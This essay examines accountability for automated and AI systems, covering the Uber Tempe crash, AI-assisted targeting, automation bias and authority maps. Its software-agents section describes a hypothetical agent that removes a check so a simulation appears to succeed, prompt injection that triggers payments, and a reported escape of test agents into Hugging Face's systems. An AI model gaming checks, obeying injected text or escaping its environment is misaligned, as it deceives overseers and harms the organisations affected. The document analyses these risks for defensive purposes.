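But Uber could have predicted that an operator would stop watching. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems, and that they are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. The operator's job therefore became harder as the software improved. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the software in control.

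The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. It also listed contributing causes: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency; Herzberg's decision to cross there; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Prosecutors pursued only Vasquez. The Yavapai County Attorney's Office reviewed the case because the local prosecutor had previously worked with Uber, and in March 2019 it found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that the prosecutor told the court Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

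It was fair to make Vasquez answer for looking away, so she was not simply a moral crumple zone. She had enough control to save Herzberg's life, which counts against applying the third step of the argument to every operator whose system fails. The crash is better evidence for the second and fourth steps. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. It also gradually removed the one-second delay in braking. Charging Vasquez may have warned other operators to pay attention, but only Uber could make these changes, and it had started making them nearly two years before she was charged.

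### Approval under time pressure

Vasquez had one car to watch. An officer who approves military strikes may have to answer for hundreds of decisions in a day.

When the United States went to war with Iran in early 2026, US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. AI-assisted systems helped to achieve that pace, according to Homeland Security Newswire. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so one reviewer working without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each target:

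24 × 60 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 86.4

Central Command's figure does not include the number of people who reviewed the targets. Ten reviewers sharing the work equally would have had more than 14 minutes per target, and a hundred would have had nearly two and a half hours. Military staff may also have examined many of the targets long before the war began. The calculation therefore cannot show how carefully anyone checked a particular target.

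Naming one person to answer for every strike has limits. Adding reviewers gives each reviewer more time per target, but the officer accountable for all of them would still have had at most 86 seconds per target that day to check their work personally. In practice the officer has to rely on the reviewers, and can answer much better for how they were chosen, trained and supervised than for each target they approved.

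Bo cites a +972 Magazine report about much faster reviews of targets marked by Lavender, a system that the Israeli military has used to identify people in Gaza as potential targets. One source told the magazine that he would spend about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the person was male. At that rate, one reviewer could approve 180 targets an hour. This is one person's account, so it cannot establish how most reviewers worked.

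On 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, according to Military Times. She wanted the military to test systems under realistic time pressure and to check that operators can interrupt them.

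Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned against treating AI as the source of every problem. If commanders decide in advance how much civilian harm they will accept, the AI works within a limit they set. They can answer for that limit even if they know nothing about the individual strike.

A forum can question the named person effectively only if it has evidence. On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. American military investigators have said that US forces were probably responsible. The school had been inside the perimeter of a naval compound until a wall separated the two, sometime between 2013 and 2016. In March, more than 120 members of Congress asked whether AI had helped to identify the school as a target, but the Pentagon had still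 not released its findings when the commission met. Without those findings, outsiders cannot tell whether a reviewer had too little time, had out-of-date information or missed something obvious.

### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Giving reviewers more time helps only if they can recognise a mistake. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and decided whether the figure an AI system had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves so they could control which ones were wrong. They used the first three tables to create a good or bad first impression of the AI and measured performance on the other seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

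The workers caught some types of mistake far more often than others. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules for a valid figure, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. The set contained few wrong answers, so the exact percentages may depend heavily on which tables were used.

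Half of the workers, chosen at random, were offered a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. The researchers suggest that the workers may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. A senior official who could lose a career has a much stronger incentive, so the experiment cannot show that accountability has no effect. But it does suggest that motivation does little to make up for not understanding the task.

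The researchers also required half of the workers to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's answer. These workers rejected slightly fewer answers, both right and wrong, so their overall accuracy did not suffer but they let more errors through. An organisation could have the same problem if it makes reviewers write a long justification for every disagreement but none for approval. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, so an enthusiast for a new system may be a bad choice to check it.

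Professionals can also rely too much on a machine. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A product that had passed proper testing would probably make fewer mistakes, but radiologists might then be even less prepared for the ones it did make.

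The evidence for this over-reliance, called automation bias, is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Many of the nine had used online workers with no stake in the result, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did a task that matched their real work. In a randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a language model's responses. Cardiologists who oversaw the model usually caught its fabrications, and the combination of cardiologist and model led to fewer errors overall.

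Human review can work, particularly when an expert has time to consider a familiar kind of case. But reviewers usually do not control those conditions, because the organisation decides whom to appoint, how many cases to send them and how easily they can disagree.

### Objections to the argument

Military law has long held commanders accountable for crimes they did not see, which seems to contradict the first step of the argument. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control troops who had killed civilians in the Philippines. His lawyers argued that American attacks had cut him off from many of those troops. The case remains controversial, and later law is more precise. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should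 have known of them and did not take the necessary and reasonable steps within their power.

This rule requires commanders to make inquiries, but liability still requires knowledge and control. By the same reasoning, a medical director who never asks how often the scan program fails cannot use ignorance as an excuse. The first step still holds if "what they could know" includes what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. Command responsibility concerns crimes by human subordinates. A weapon cannot commit a crime, so a commander who uses an unreliable one would have to be held liable on another basis, such as recklessness in deciding to use it.

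Being named gives people a reason to demand information they would not otherwise receive, so the division of knowledge and control may not be as fixed as the second step assumes. The regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, partly because he had not challenged a supplier's assurances, which implies that he could have. Naming someone may therefore bring together information that would otherwise stay in separate organisations.

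This works best before the organisation buys the system, because the supplier still wants the sale. It is less effective once the organisation depends on the system, and it does not help an operator who has one second to react. It also cannot produce information that does not exist, such as a warning about a risk the supplier has not noticed.

One could also object that the named person accepted the job, even if they may know too little. Senior officers receive rank and pay partly for taking risks, and armies have always used weapons that sometimes miss. Sparrow considered a version of this objection and thought that holding the commander responsible became less fair as more of the outcome depended on the weapon's own choices.

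Whether someone has accepted a risk also depends on whether they understood it and could have refused it. A general can decline to deploy a weapon, but a test driver who objects to working alone may have to resign. People can also accept some consequences but not others. An executive might reasonably agree to explain any failure in public and to resign over a serious one, but not to go to prison for someone else's mistake. If the post comes without powers and protection, the person has accepted a risk that they can do nothing to reduce.

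The fourth step assumes that naming someone who could not have prevented the harm is pointless. However, accountability can be imputed, meaning attached to someone who was not personally at fault. For example, employers often have to pay for harm their staff cause at work, and ministers sometimes resign over failures they knew nothing about. If the hospital's medical director had to answer for every death involving the scan program, he would owe the patient's family an explanation and an apology even if he had done nothing wrong.

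That would be worth something to the family, so the fourth step is too sweeping. But imputed accountability does not justify punishing or morally condemning the person, since it does not require that they did anything wrong. It makes the next death less likely only if the director can put pressure on the people who can fix the program. Few individuals could afford to compensate the victims. An organisation usually has more money and more control over its own systems, so it is a better candidate for this kind of accountability.

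The four objections weaken the argument most when the named person is a senior official who answers for a process, such as how an organisation tests and approves its systems. That person has time to ask questions and may be able to act on the answers. The objections weaken it least when the person is an operator who has to answer for an outcome they had only a few seconds to change.

### Whether accountability gaps are inevitable

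Even if organisations choose their accountable people well, there may be nobody to blame for some harms. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller thinks this problem is not unique to autonomous weapons. According to Bo's reply to his 2023 article, Heller points out that human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake without committing a crime, for example when a soldier attacks a civilian vehicle that he genuinely believes is an enemy tank. Heller thinks the accountability gap that autonomous weapons create matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists. He expects these weapons to identify targets more accurately than soldiers do, which could make such mistakes less common.

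Bo agrees that war already has an accountability gap, but not that we have to accept it. She thinks people too often use the word "mistake" to hide failures in how a military selects targets. She quotes the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how each person involved in a strike can pass on the blame. The analyst who estimates civilian casualties may feel that the commander pushed for an unrealistically low number. The commander can then claim to have relied on good information. Both can blame the intelligence for not showing that the strike would set off further explosions, and if an AI system was involved, they can blame that too.

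She also thinks that Heller's comparison between human and machine errors does not work. Militaries do not publish good statistics on how often their soldiers misidentify targets, so there is no reliable human error rate for comparison. A weapon's accuracy in tests may not carry over to a new conflict with different conditions. Most armed forces also plan for people and machines to work together, so it may be impossible to assign an error to one or the other. Bo refers to a "forced error", a person's mistake that the rest of the system had made inevitable.

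Heller is right that the existence of a gap does not show that autonomous weapons make things worse. Critics need some reason to think the gap will grow, and Bo does not measure its size either. But a weapon could kill fewer civilians and still make it harder to find out who was responsible for each death. This would count as progress in Heller's comparison if there were fewer deaths in total for which nobody was held to account. Bo would still require the military to explain why it had organised its targeting in a way that left nobody responsible.

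Bo wants courts to reconsider what prosecutors need to prove. The law on attacks against civilians mostly requires intent, which is hard to prove when a person only supervises a system. She expects courts to pay more attention to people who knew about a risk and failed to act on it. When she wrote, nobody had prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or other AI targeting system, so it was unclear how courts would do this. She warns that they might simply blame the operator or the commander. To avoid that, a prosecutor would have to establish who could have foreseen the attack and who could have stopped it, including the people who designed and tested the system years earlier.

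## Mapping who has authority to make the system act, change or stop

An authority map records who can make a system act, change it or stop it. It is an attempt to establish this before an attack, because afterwards a prosecutor usually has to rely on whatever records survive to work out who could have stopped it.

### How a map differs from similar documents

Most organisations already keep documents that look like an authority map. An organisation chart shows who manages whom. A table of roles shows who should carry out, approve or be told about each task. A list of access permissions shows which accounts may read or change each part of a computer system.

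In the hospital with the scan program, the organisation chart shows that the head of radiology reports to the medical director. The table of roles gives the director the job of approving updates, and the permissions list includes a support account that lets the supplier change settings. Someone could read all three and still not know whether the supplier could reorder tonight's queue without anyone at the hospital agreeing, because that depends on how these powers combine. An authority map shows how they combine.

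The map also has to separate formal permission from practical ability, because a person can have one without the other. The supplier's technician may need the hospital's consent to change a setting but be able to change it without asking. The medical director is allowed to withdraw the program at any time, but if nobody on the night shift knows how to restore the old queue, an order given at night will have no effect until morning. The hospital should block the technician from changing settings without consent and train the night shift to restore the old queue.

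### Working out who can open a gate

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) sets out a method for finding who has practical control of an automated system. The paper uses "authority" to mean ability, with or without permission.

An invented example illustrates their method. A water company has a gate that releases water from a reservoir into a river, where a sudden release could drown someone. The gate opens only if the control room sends a command, a policy server checks the command against the company's rules and approves it, and a local controller at the gate detects no obstruction. The company's IT department runs the server, and its field engineers run the local controller.

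The core of the method has five steps:

1. Choose one consequential action and the exact event that counts as its happening.
2. List every power that could help to cause or prevent it, including powers used only for maintenance or emergencies.
3. Group together the people and components that are under common control.
4. Find every complete route to the action, and note which groups each route needs.
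5. Cross out any set of groups that contains a smaller set able to cause the action.

The event here is the gate opening. The gate may stay shut even after someone requests, approves and commands a release, and it can also open without any of these steps. Closing the gate is a separate action and needs its own analysis.

For the second step, Wu and colleagues distinguish nine kinds of authority:

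| Authority | In the gate example |
|---|---|
| Proposal | A river engineer asks for a release |
| Authorisation | The company's rules allow releases of that size |
| Approval | The shift manager agrees to this release |
| Command | The control room tells the gate to open |
| Policy decision | The server checks the command against the rules |
| Policy update | The IT department changes the rules |
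| Veto | The local controller refuses because something is in the way |
| Execution | Whoever can get the gate open, alone or together |
| Evidence | Whoever writes, keeps or deletes the log |

The analysis determines who has execution authority, so nobody can fill in that entry at the start. The list also needs to include powers that are not visible in routine operation, such as replacing software, recovering a lost password, overriding a refusal or using a maintenance connection.

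Wu and colleagues call each group in the third step a trust domain. Its members share an administrator, a source of updates, a set of keys or some other form of control, so anyone who controls one member may control them all. Suppose two of three managers must approve a large payment, but one help desk can reset all three passwords. The help desk could supply both approvals, so the three managers count as a single domain.

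The grouping depends on what the company is worried about. A thief with one stolen password might control only the policy server, while a dishonest chief executive might give orders to the control room, the IT department and the engineers.

The last two steps have a simple mathematical form. If R(w) is the set of domains that route *w* needs, a group of domains X can cause the action whenever

R(w) ⊆ X for at least one route *w*.

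The sets that survive the fifth step are minimal, meaning that none of them would still work with a member removed.

At first the gate has one minimal set, consisting of the control room, the policy server and the local controller. Suppose one vendor supplied the software for both the server and the controller, and kept a key for installing updates remotely. The vendor could rewrite both programs to approve every command, and would then need only a command from the control room to open the gate. If the key also let the vendor send commands, the vendor could open the gate alone.

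| Vendor's powers | Minimal sets that can open the gate | Who can block every opening alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | Control room + policy server + local controller | Any of the three |
| Can rewrite the server and controller | Control room + policy server + local controller; control room + vendor | Control room or vendor |
| Can also send commands | Control room + policy server + local controller; vendor | Vendor |

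The vendor can block an opening because it could also rewrite the server to refuse everything. Once the vendor has the key, the IT department and the engineers can no longer reliably veto an opening, although their daily work looks the same. To restore the engineers' veto, the company could install a switch at the gate that an engineer has to turn before the controller accepts an update.

Wu and colleagues also test whether each checkpoint is independent of the people it is supposed to check. They ask whether those people could change its rules, switch it off, bypass it or supply all the inputs it needs to approve a request. The last is easy to overlook. Suppose the policy server approves a release when the river is low, but the control room types in the river level. The gate still can't open without the server, so the server stays in the minimal set, but it adds no independent check. It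 would add some if it took the level from a river gauge that the control room cannot alter.

### Who controls the records

Wu and colleagues map control over records separately from the power to veto an action, because a system can have good logs without a reliable veto, or the reverse. They ask who can produce a record, vouch for it, preserve it, suppress it and decide which version is official.

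One of their examples compares two versions of a system for releasing new software. In both, the same team can release software without anyone else's agreement. In the first, outsiders keep the records of refused releases and decide which account is official. In the second, the team can delete those records and make its own account the official one. A list of who can release software would be identical for both, but an investigator could check the team's story only in the first.

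It is dangerous when the people who can cause an action can also choose the official account of it and remove every record that contradicts that account. A team that writes its own log does not necessarily control the evidence, since someone else may hold a copy. Even independent records can be wrong or incomplete, and Wu and colleagues do not offer a way to check their accuracy.

### A company's analysis of its own device

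Wu, Wang and Zhang, who work for the Chinese company Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, applied the method to the company's protocol for producing digital signatures. The ordinary route needs five domains: a Linux computer that prepares the request, a user's key, an online service's key, a component called the Arbiter that checks the signatures made with those two keys, and a secure component that produces the final signature.

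The Arbiter checks the signatures against stored certificates, files that identify the genuine keys. Wu and colleagues found that the Linux computer could overwrite these certificates by sending a message, and found no separate approval step. Whoever controlled that computer could install certificates for their own keys and then supply both signatures, which would pass the Arbiter's check. This reduced the smallest known set from five domains to three: the Linux computer, the Arbiter and the secure component. The Linux computer still could not produce the final signature alone.

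The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the company paid for the work. The code and design documents are not public, and nobody has independently reproduced the analysis. The researchers examined a snapshot of the code, so a device in use might behave differently. They also assumed that different parties control the Arbiter and the secure component. If one team could update both, the smallest known set would fall from three domains to two.

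The result is plausible, since employees have little reason to invent a weakness in their employer's protocol. It also shows how an ordinary maintenance function can remove two parties whose agreement seems essential. But the paper's other five cases are invented, and the researchers decided what result to expect from each variation before analysing it. These cases show that the method can distinguish between arrangements that look alike, but they don't show that an outsider could use it to find a weakness in an unfamiliar system.

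### Adding information and responsibility

A useful map of authority has to show what each party can see as well as what it can do. Suppose operators in a control room open a gate on a river while a canoeist is just downstream, because their camera feed has frozen on an earlier image of empty water. They had the power to keep the gate shut but saw no reason to.

Safety engineers already draw diagrams showing the commands a controller sends to a process and the feedback it receives. In Nancy Leveson's control loop, which Thomas (2018) reproduces in *STPA intro*, the controller can be a person or a machine. It acts on a "process model", its beliefs about the current state of the process and how that state can change, and the feedback is supposed to keep those beliefs up to date. At the water company, one arrow would run from the control room to the gate and another from the camera to the control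 room.

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) is a guide to using these diagrams on real projects through System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). According to Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2020), engineers decide which losses to prevent, draw the control structure, look for commands that would be unsafe and then work out what could lead to them. Slides published by IPA, a Japanese technology agency, give the example of a computer that opens a catalyst valve while the water valve is shut. The computer's rules might be faulty, or it might have followed good rules when its record of the water valve's state was wrong or information was missing.

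An authority map should record where each party's information comes from, how quickly it arrives and who could change or withhold it, as well as each party's powers. In the Tempe crash, Rafaela Vasquez could brake at any time, but Uber's software didn't alert her when it began its one-second delay. A map that listed only powers would have shown that she controlled the brakes, but not that she lacked this alert.

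The map also needs to show what each party is responsible for. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of "responsible". An actor can be causally responsible for an event, have a task or duty that comes with a role, be legally liable, or be morally responsible. Causing an event is usually necessary for legal liability and moral responsibility, but never enough for either.

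Porter and colleagues use a test for causes that resembles the search for minimal sets. Something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the event. They apply this test to an imaginary cargo ship that loses contact with its remote operator just before a collision. The ship switches to autonomous mode, but salt on its camera lenses stops it from detecting the other vessel, and several of that vessel's crew die. The operator's failure to send a command was a cause of the collision, but they do not think the operator was morally responsible for that failure, because the lost connection made sending one impossible. They look instead at the people who could have predicted that salt would blind the cameras and could have done something about it.

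Minimal sets show who can cause an action, such as steering the ship, but harm often follows from a failure to act, such as when nobody cleans the lenses. The company therefore has to add maintenance and monitoring duties to the map. According to Porter and colleagues, a fairly assigned duty should be clear, suit the context, be feasible and not conflict with the person's other duties. They consider it unfeasible, for example, to expect a human to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds.

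To find duties that nobody holds, the company could map all the ways the system could fail and all the ways a person could fail while using it, and ask of each one, "With whom would the buck stop?" Holland Michel (2024) recommends this exercise in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*. He uses "accountability surface" to mean how far the people involved in a use of force can actually be held accountable for undue harm, by analogy with "attack surface", the computer security term for the places where a hacker could get into a system.

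With these additions, a map for the gate might look like this, assuming that the vendor can rewrite the software but cannot send commands:

| Party | Formal permission | Practical ability | Information | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control room | Order or refuse a release | The same, and can open the gate with the vendor's help | Camera picture and river level | Each decision to open |
| IT department | Change the server's rules with a manager's consent | Change the rules at any time | Commands, but not the gate | Whether the rules are right |
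| Field engineers | Maintain the gate and close it by hand | The same | The gate itself, when on site | The camera and the obstruction check |
| Vendor | Install updates that the company has approved | Install any update | Software versions, but not the river | What each update changes |

The field engineers are now responsible for the frozen camera. But they see it only when they are on site, so the company also needs an alarm to alert them when the picture stops changing.

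### Drone swarms

Authority is harder to map in a drone swarm, because many machines may contribute to one decision. Burak Oktenli, who writes about the governance of autonomous systems, describes three ways of organising a swarm in *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), a Lieber Institute opinion piece about the war in Ukraine. In a small group, the drones may attack only if each one's own targeting threshold is met. A large operation may succeed as long as enough drones reach their targets. In the third arrangement, one drone leads and the others follow.

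A simplified swarm of ten drones shows how the rule affects a map. Suppose each drone judges whether an object is a target, and the swarm attacks according to one of these rules:

| Rule | Minimal sets of drones that can trigger an attack | Fewest drones that can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must agree | 1 | 1 |
| Any six must agree | 210 | 5 |
| The leader decides | 1 | 1, the leader |

The 210 is the number of ways to choose six drones from ten. If an enemy could hijack drones one at a time, each drone would be a separate trust domain and these differences would matter a great deal. But if all ten run the same software and one team can update it, they form a single domain. Ten matching judgements may then be the same judgement repeated, and the map would show that the team controls the swarm under every rule.

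Oktenli nonetheless thinks some rules make it easier than others to hold someone accountable. He associates the small-group rule with Ukrainian teams early in the war, in which people explicitly confirmed targets and left a record. He thinks that in large operations responsibility spreads across the whole group, and no single drone's behaviour shows whether the attack was lawful. With a leader, the decision is easier to find, but the person who set the leader's parameters may not have understood what the followers would do.

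The method can capture part of this if the map includes people as well as drones. The minimal set then includes ten operators if each drone has to wait for its own operator, but no operators if each drone checks a threshold in software, even though "all ten must agree" describes both arrangements. Porter and colleagues note that a swarm can count as many systems or as one. For an authority map, the choice should depend on whether separate people control the drones.

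The people who design the swarm settle where a human must decide before it flies. Oktenli writes that "a commander cannot retroactively locate a human decision that the architecture never required." Countries must already carry out a legal review of new weapons, and he wants that review to identify where a person decides in each mode of operation. This seems a reasonable use of an authority map, because a reviewer who finds no such point can still ask for one.

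He also warns that an enemy could gradually distort a swarm's picture of its surroundings over several weeks. The drones would agree with each other and their logs would look orderly, even though their shared picture was wrong. The map therefore needs to show who supplies that picture and who checks it against another source.

### Software agents

A software agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose a series of actions and carry them out with digital tools. In practice, its authority comes from those tools and the passwords or keys it can use. The same model may be able to shut down a server in one organisation but only read a log in another, so a map of authority has to describe the particular installation.

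Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, distinguish what agents can do from what they are authorised to do. They reviewed 22 systems that use language models to help run online services, and judged each by the behaviour its developers had tested. Fourteen gave advice for a person to act on, and another six could also investigate faults but not change anything. Only two could make changes, both within tight restrictions, and neither had been tested in a controlled comparison on a live service. The review covers one field up to August 2026, so agents elsewhere may have wider powers.

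The ability to read what a system is doing can be hard to separate from the ability to change it. Zhao and colleagues point out that the software used to inspect traffic between parts of an online service can often redirect that traffic too. An entry such as "has access to the network tool" is therefore too vague for a map of authority.

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory imagines an agent with more authority than its task needs. The agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation, and it can read the error messages, change the settings and run the simulation again. The easiest way to make the simulation finish may be to loosen a tolerance or remove the check that revealed the problem. The agent would then complete its task, but the scientists might never learn that the result was unreliable.

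A human scientist who did this would risk their career, but the agent has no career to lose, so the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this "accountability asymmetry". He recommends that the process proposing an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. In the simulation example, the agent could propose a new tolerance, but a scientist would have to approve it and the agent could not edit the log.

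A second program creates this separation only if a different party controls it. Wu and colleagues compare two versions of an agent that transfers money, both with the same number of components, including a final checkpoint before the transfer. In the first, one party controls every component and can make the transfer alone. In the second, another party controls the checkpoint and its updates, so the transfer needs both parties. If a company lets an agent's administrator also manage the program that checks the agent, the administrator can likewise act alone.

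The map may also have to include outsiders. Some agents can mistake text in an email or on a web page for an instruction, a weakness called prompt injection. If such an agent can also send payments, anyone who can email it may be able to trigger a payment from the company's account.

### Objections to mapping

A map of who has power over a system doesn't settle who must answer for what the system does. Wu and colleagues say that their results do not establish permission, legitimacy or moral responsibility. If the vendor opens the gate alone and someone drowns, a law, a contract or a regulator has to determine whether the vendor or the water company should answer to the family. But the map can show that the control room's manager would be a poor choice for the only accountable person, because the vendor could open the gate without the manager knowing or being able to prevent it.

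The map can also miss a route, such as an old maintenance connection that an engineer forgot or a supplier never mentioned. A missed route would not invalidate a correct finding that the vendor can open the gate alone, but it could disprove a claim that *nobody else* can open it. The company should treat claims of this second kind as provisional and pay people to try to disprove them.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. No list of the agents' permissions would have included access to Hugging Face. A map of authority could have shown what the agents could reach if the barrier around them failed, but only if the people making it had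 considered that possibility.

Even a complete map goes out of date. The vendor may sell its business, an employee may share a password, or someone may give an agent a new tool. Holland Michel expects the accountability surface to shrink steadily unless organisations work to maintain it. The water company could require a review of the map whenever a supplier, key or update arrangement changes, and tie the review to its procedure for controlling updates. That takes time, and Wu and colleagues did not record how long their analyses took. It would be sensible to start with the few actions that could kill someone or cause serious damage.

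A detailed map might worsen the problem of many hands by making it easier for each person to blame someone else. In 2018, countries discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations considered a diagram showing points of human involvement at every stage, from development to use. Holland Michel doubts that each additional point strengthens accountability, because more points may make it harder to tell who was responsible.

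This is a real risk, but minimal sets give people less room to divide the blame than it might seem. If the gate could open only if three people agreed, any one of them could have kept it shut. Each has to explain their whole decision and cannot claim to be responsible for just a third of the outcome. This is fair only if they had the information to decide and a real chance to refuse, and the map should show whether they did. The family of someone who drowned would still need one person or organisation to approach first, so the water company should name one as well as drawing the map.

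## Limiting the conditions in which the system may operate

An authority map shows who can open the water company's gate, but not whether they should open it at night, during a flood or while canoeists are on the river. The company could set operating bounds for the gate by deciding this in advance and building the gate to stay shut in those conditions.

Operating bounds are most useful where nobody will have time to intervene. A radiologist with 300 scans in her queue cannot study each one before the program sorts it, but the hospital may have had months to decide which scans the program should sort.

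### What a bound contains

A complete bound has four parts. Suppose the hospital finds out that its program does badly on images from older scanners and decides to limit it:

| Part | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| Permitted conditions | Chest scans of adults, taken on one of six tested scanners |
| Means of sensing them | The program reads the patient's age and the scanner's serial number from the image file |
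| Response on leaving them | The program leaves the scan in order of arrival and marks it "unsorted" |
| Who set them, and until when | The head of radiology, for six months or until the next update |

If the program can't tell which scanner took an image, it can't apply the limit. Even if it can, an old scanner's images may end up at the bottom of the queue if the hospital hasn't decided what should happen to them, and that is the harm the hospital wanted to prevent. If nobody is named as responsible for the limit, nobody can explain why those six scanners qualified. Without an end date, the limit may stay in force after the hospital replaces the scanners or the version of the program it tested.

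A bound is different from an instruction, which tells a system what to do, and from a performance target, which states how well it should do it. Suppose the hospital's target is to catch 95% of collapsed lungs. The program catches 99% of them on newer scanners and 60% on older ones, and a tenth of the cases come from older scanners:

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%

The hospital would meet its target even though the program missed two in five collapsed lungs on the older machines. An operating bound would prevent the program from being used on patients imaged with those machines.

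An instruction to an AI agent is weaker than an operating bound because the agent may not follow it. A water company could tell an agent never to open a gate after dark, but the agent might misread the instruction, or an outsider might persuade it to make an exception. The rule becomes a bound when a separate component checks the time and refuses the command, provided that whoever controls the agent can't also change that component.

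### Automated cars

Engineers who build automated cars call a driving system's operating bounds its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is designed to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The term comes from SAE International, which publishes the standard vocabulary for automated driving.

SAE's scheme classifies a car's level of automation partly by what happens at the edge of its operating domain. A Level 3 car prompts a person to take over, while a Level 4 car has to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, usually by stopping somewhere safe. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that went on sale in Germany in 2022, could at first drive only on certain motorways at up to 60 km/h. The car had a sensor in the wheel well to detect wet roads. If the driver ignored a request to take over for about ten seconds, the car braked to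 a stop with its hazard lights on.

Other carmakers have stated conditions without enforcing them. In May 2016 a Tesla driver died near Williston, Florida, when his car hit a lorry crossing the highway. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering function only on roads where no traffic crosses, but the car let him use it on this highway. The NTSB warned that misuse would continue unless such systems could operate only in the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019 another driver died in a very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, and this time the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions among the contributing causes.

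The driver is responsible for staying within a limit that appears only in the manual. If the car enforces the limit, the manufacturer becomes responsible for whether the enforcement works, and it is in a much better position to test that.

A fallback can also cause harm. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco after another car threw her into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the taxi had not detected where she was.

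### Limits on weapons

With an autonomous weapon, the person who switches it on does not know exactly what it will attack, or when and where, because its surroundings trigger the attack. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, treat this as the core problem. They recommend combining three types of control:

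- **Limits on the weapon** restrict its targets, its task, its effects, and where and for how long it operates. They also include ways to deactivate it and mechanisms that make it fail safely.
- **Limits on the environment** confine the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out while it is operating.
- **Human–machine interaction** lets a user supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

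Keeping civilians out changes the surroundings to suit the machine. The water company would do the same if it closed the river to boats before each release.

A military can partly trade these controls against each other. If jamming is likely to cut the link to the operator, supervision will be of little use, so the limits on the weapon and its environment must be tighter. Boulanin and colleagues think the law requires enough control in total for the user to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them. What counts as reasonably certain is a judgement on which two commanders could easily disagree.

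### What the Pentagon requires

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time frame and geographic area that match the commander's and operator's intentions, along with any other relevant constraints. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, a weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. A weapon that has lost its communications link to the operator therefore has to end the engagement.

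The directive does not set the area or the number of minutes. Those depend on the mission, so a commander has to choose them. An investigator would need the commander's record to find out what they were.

Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve some types of autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

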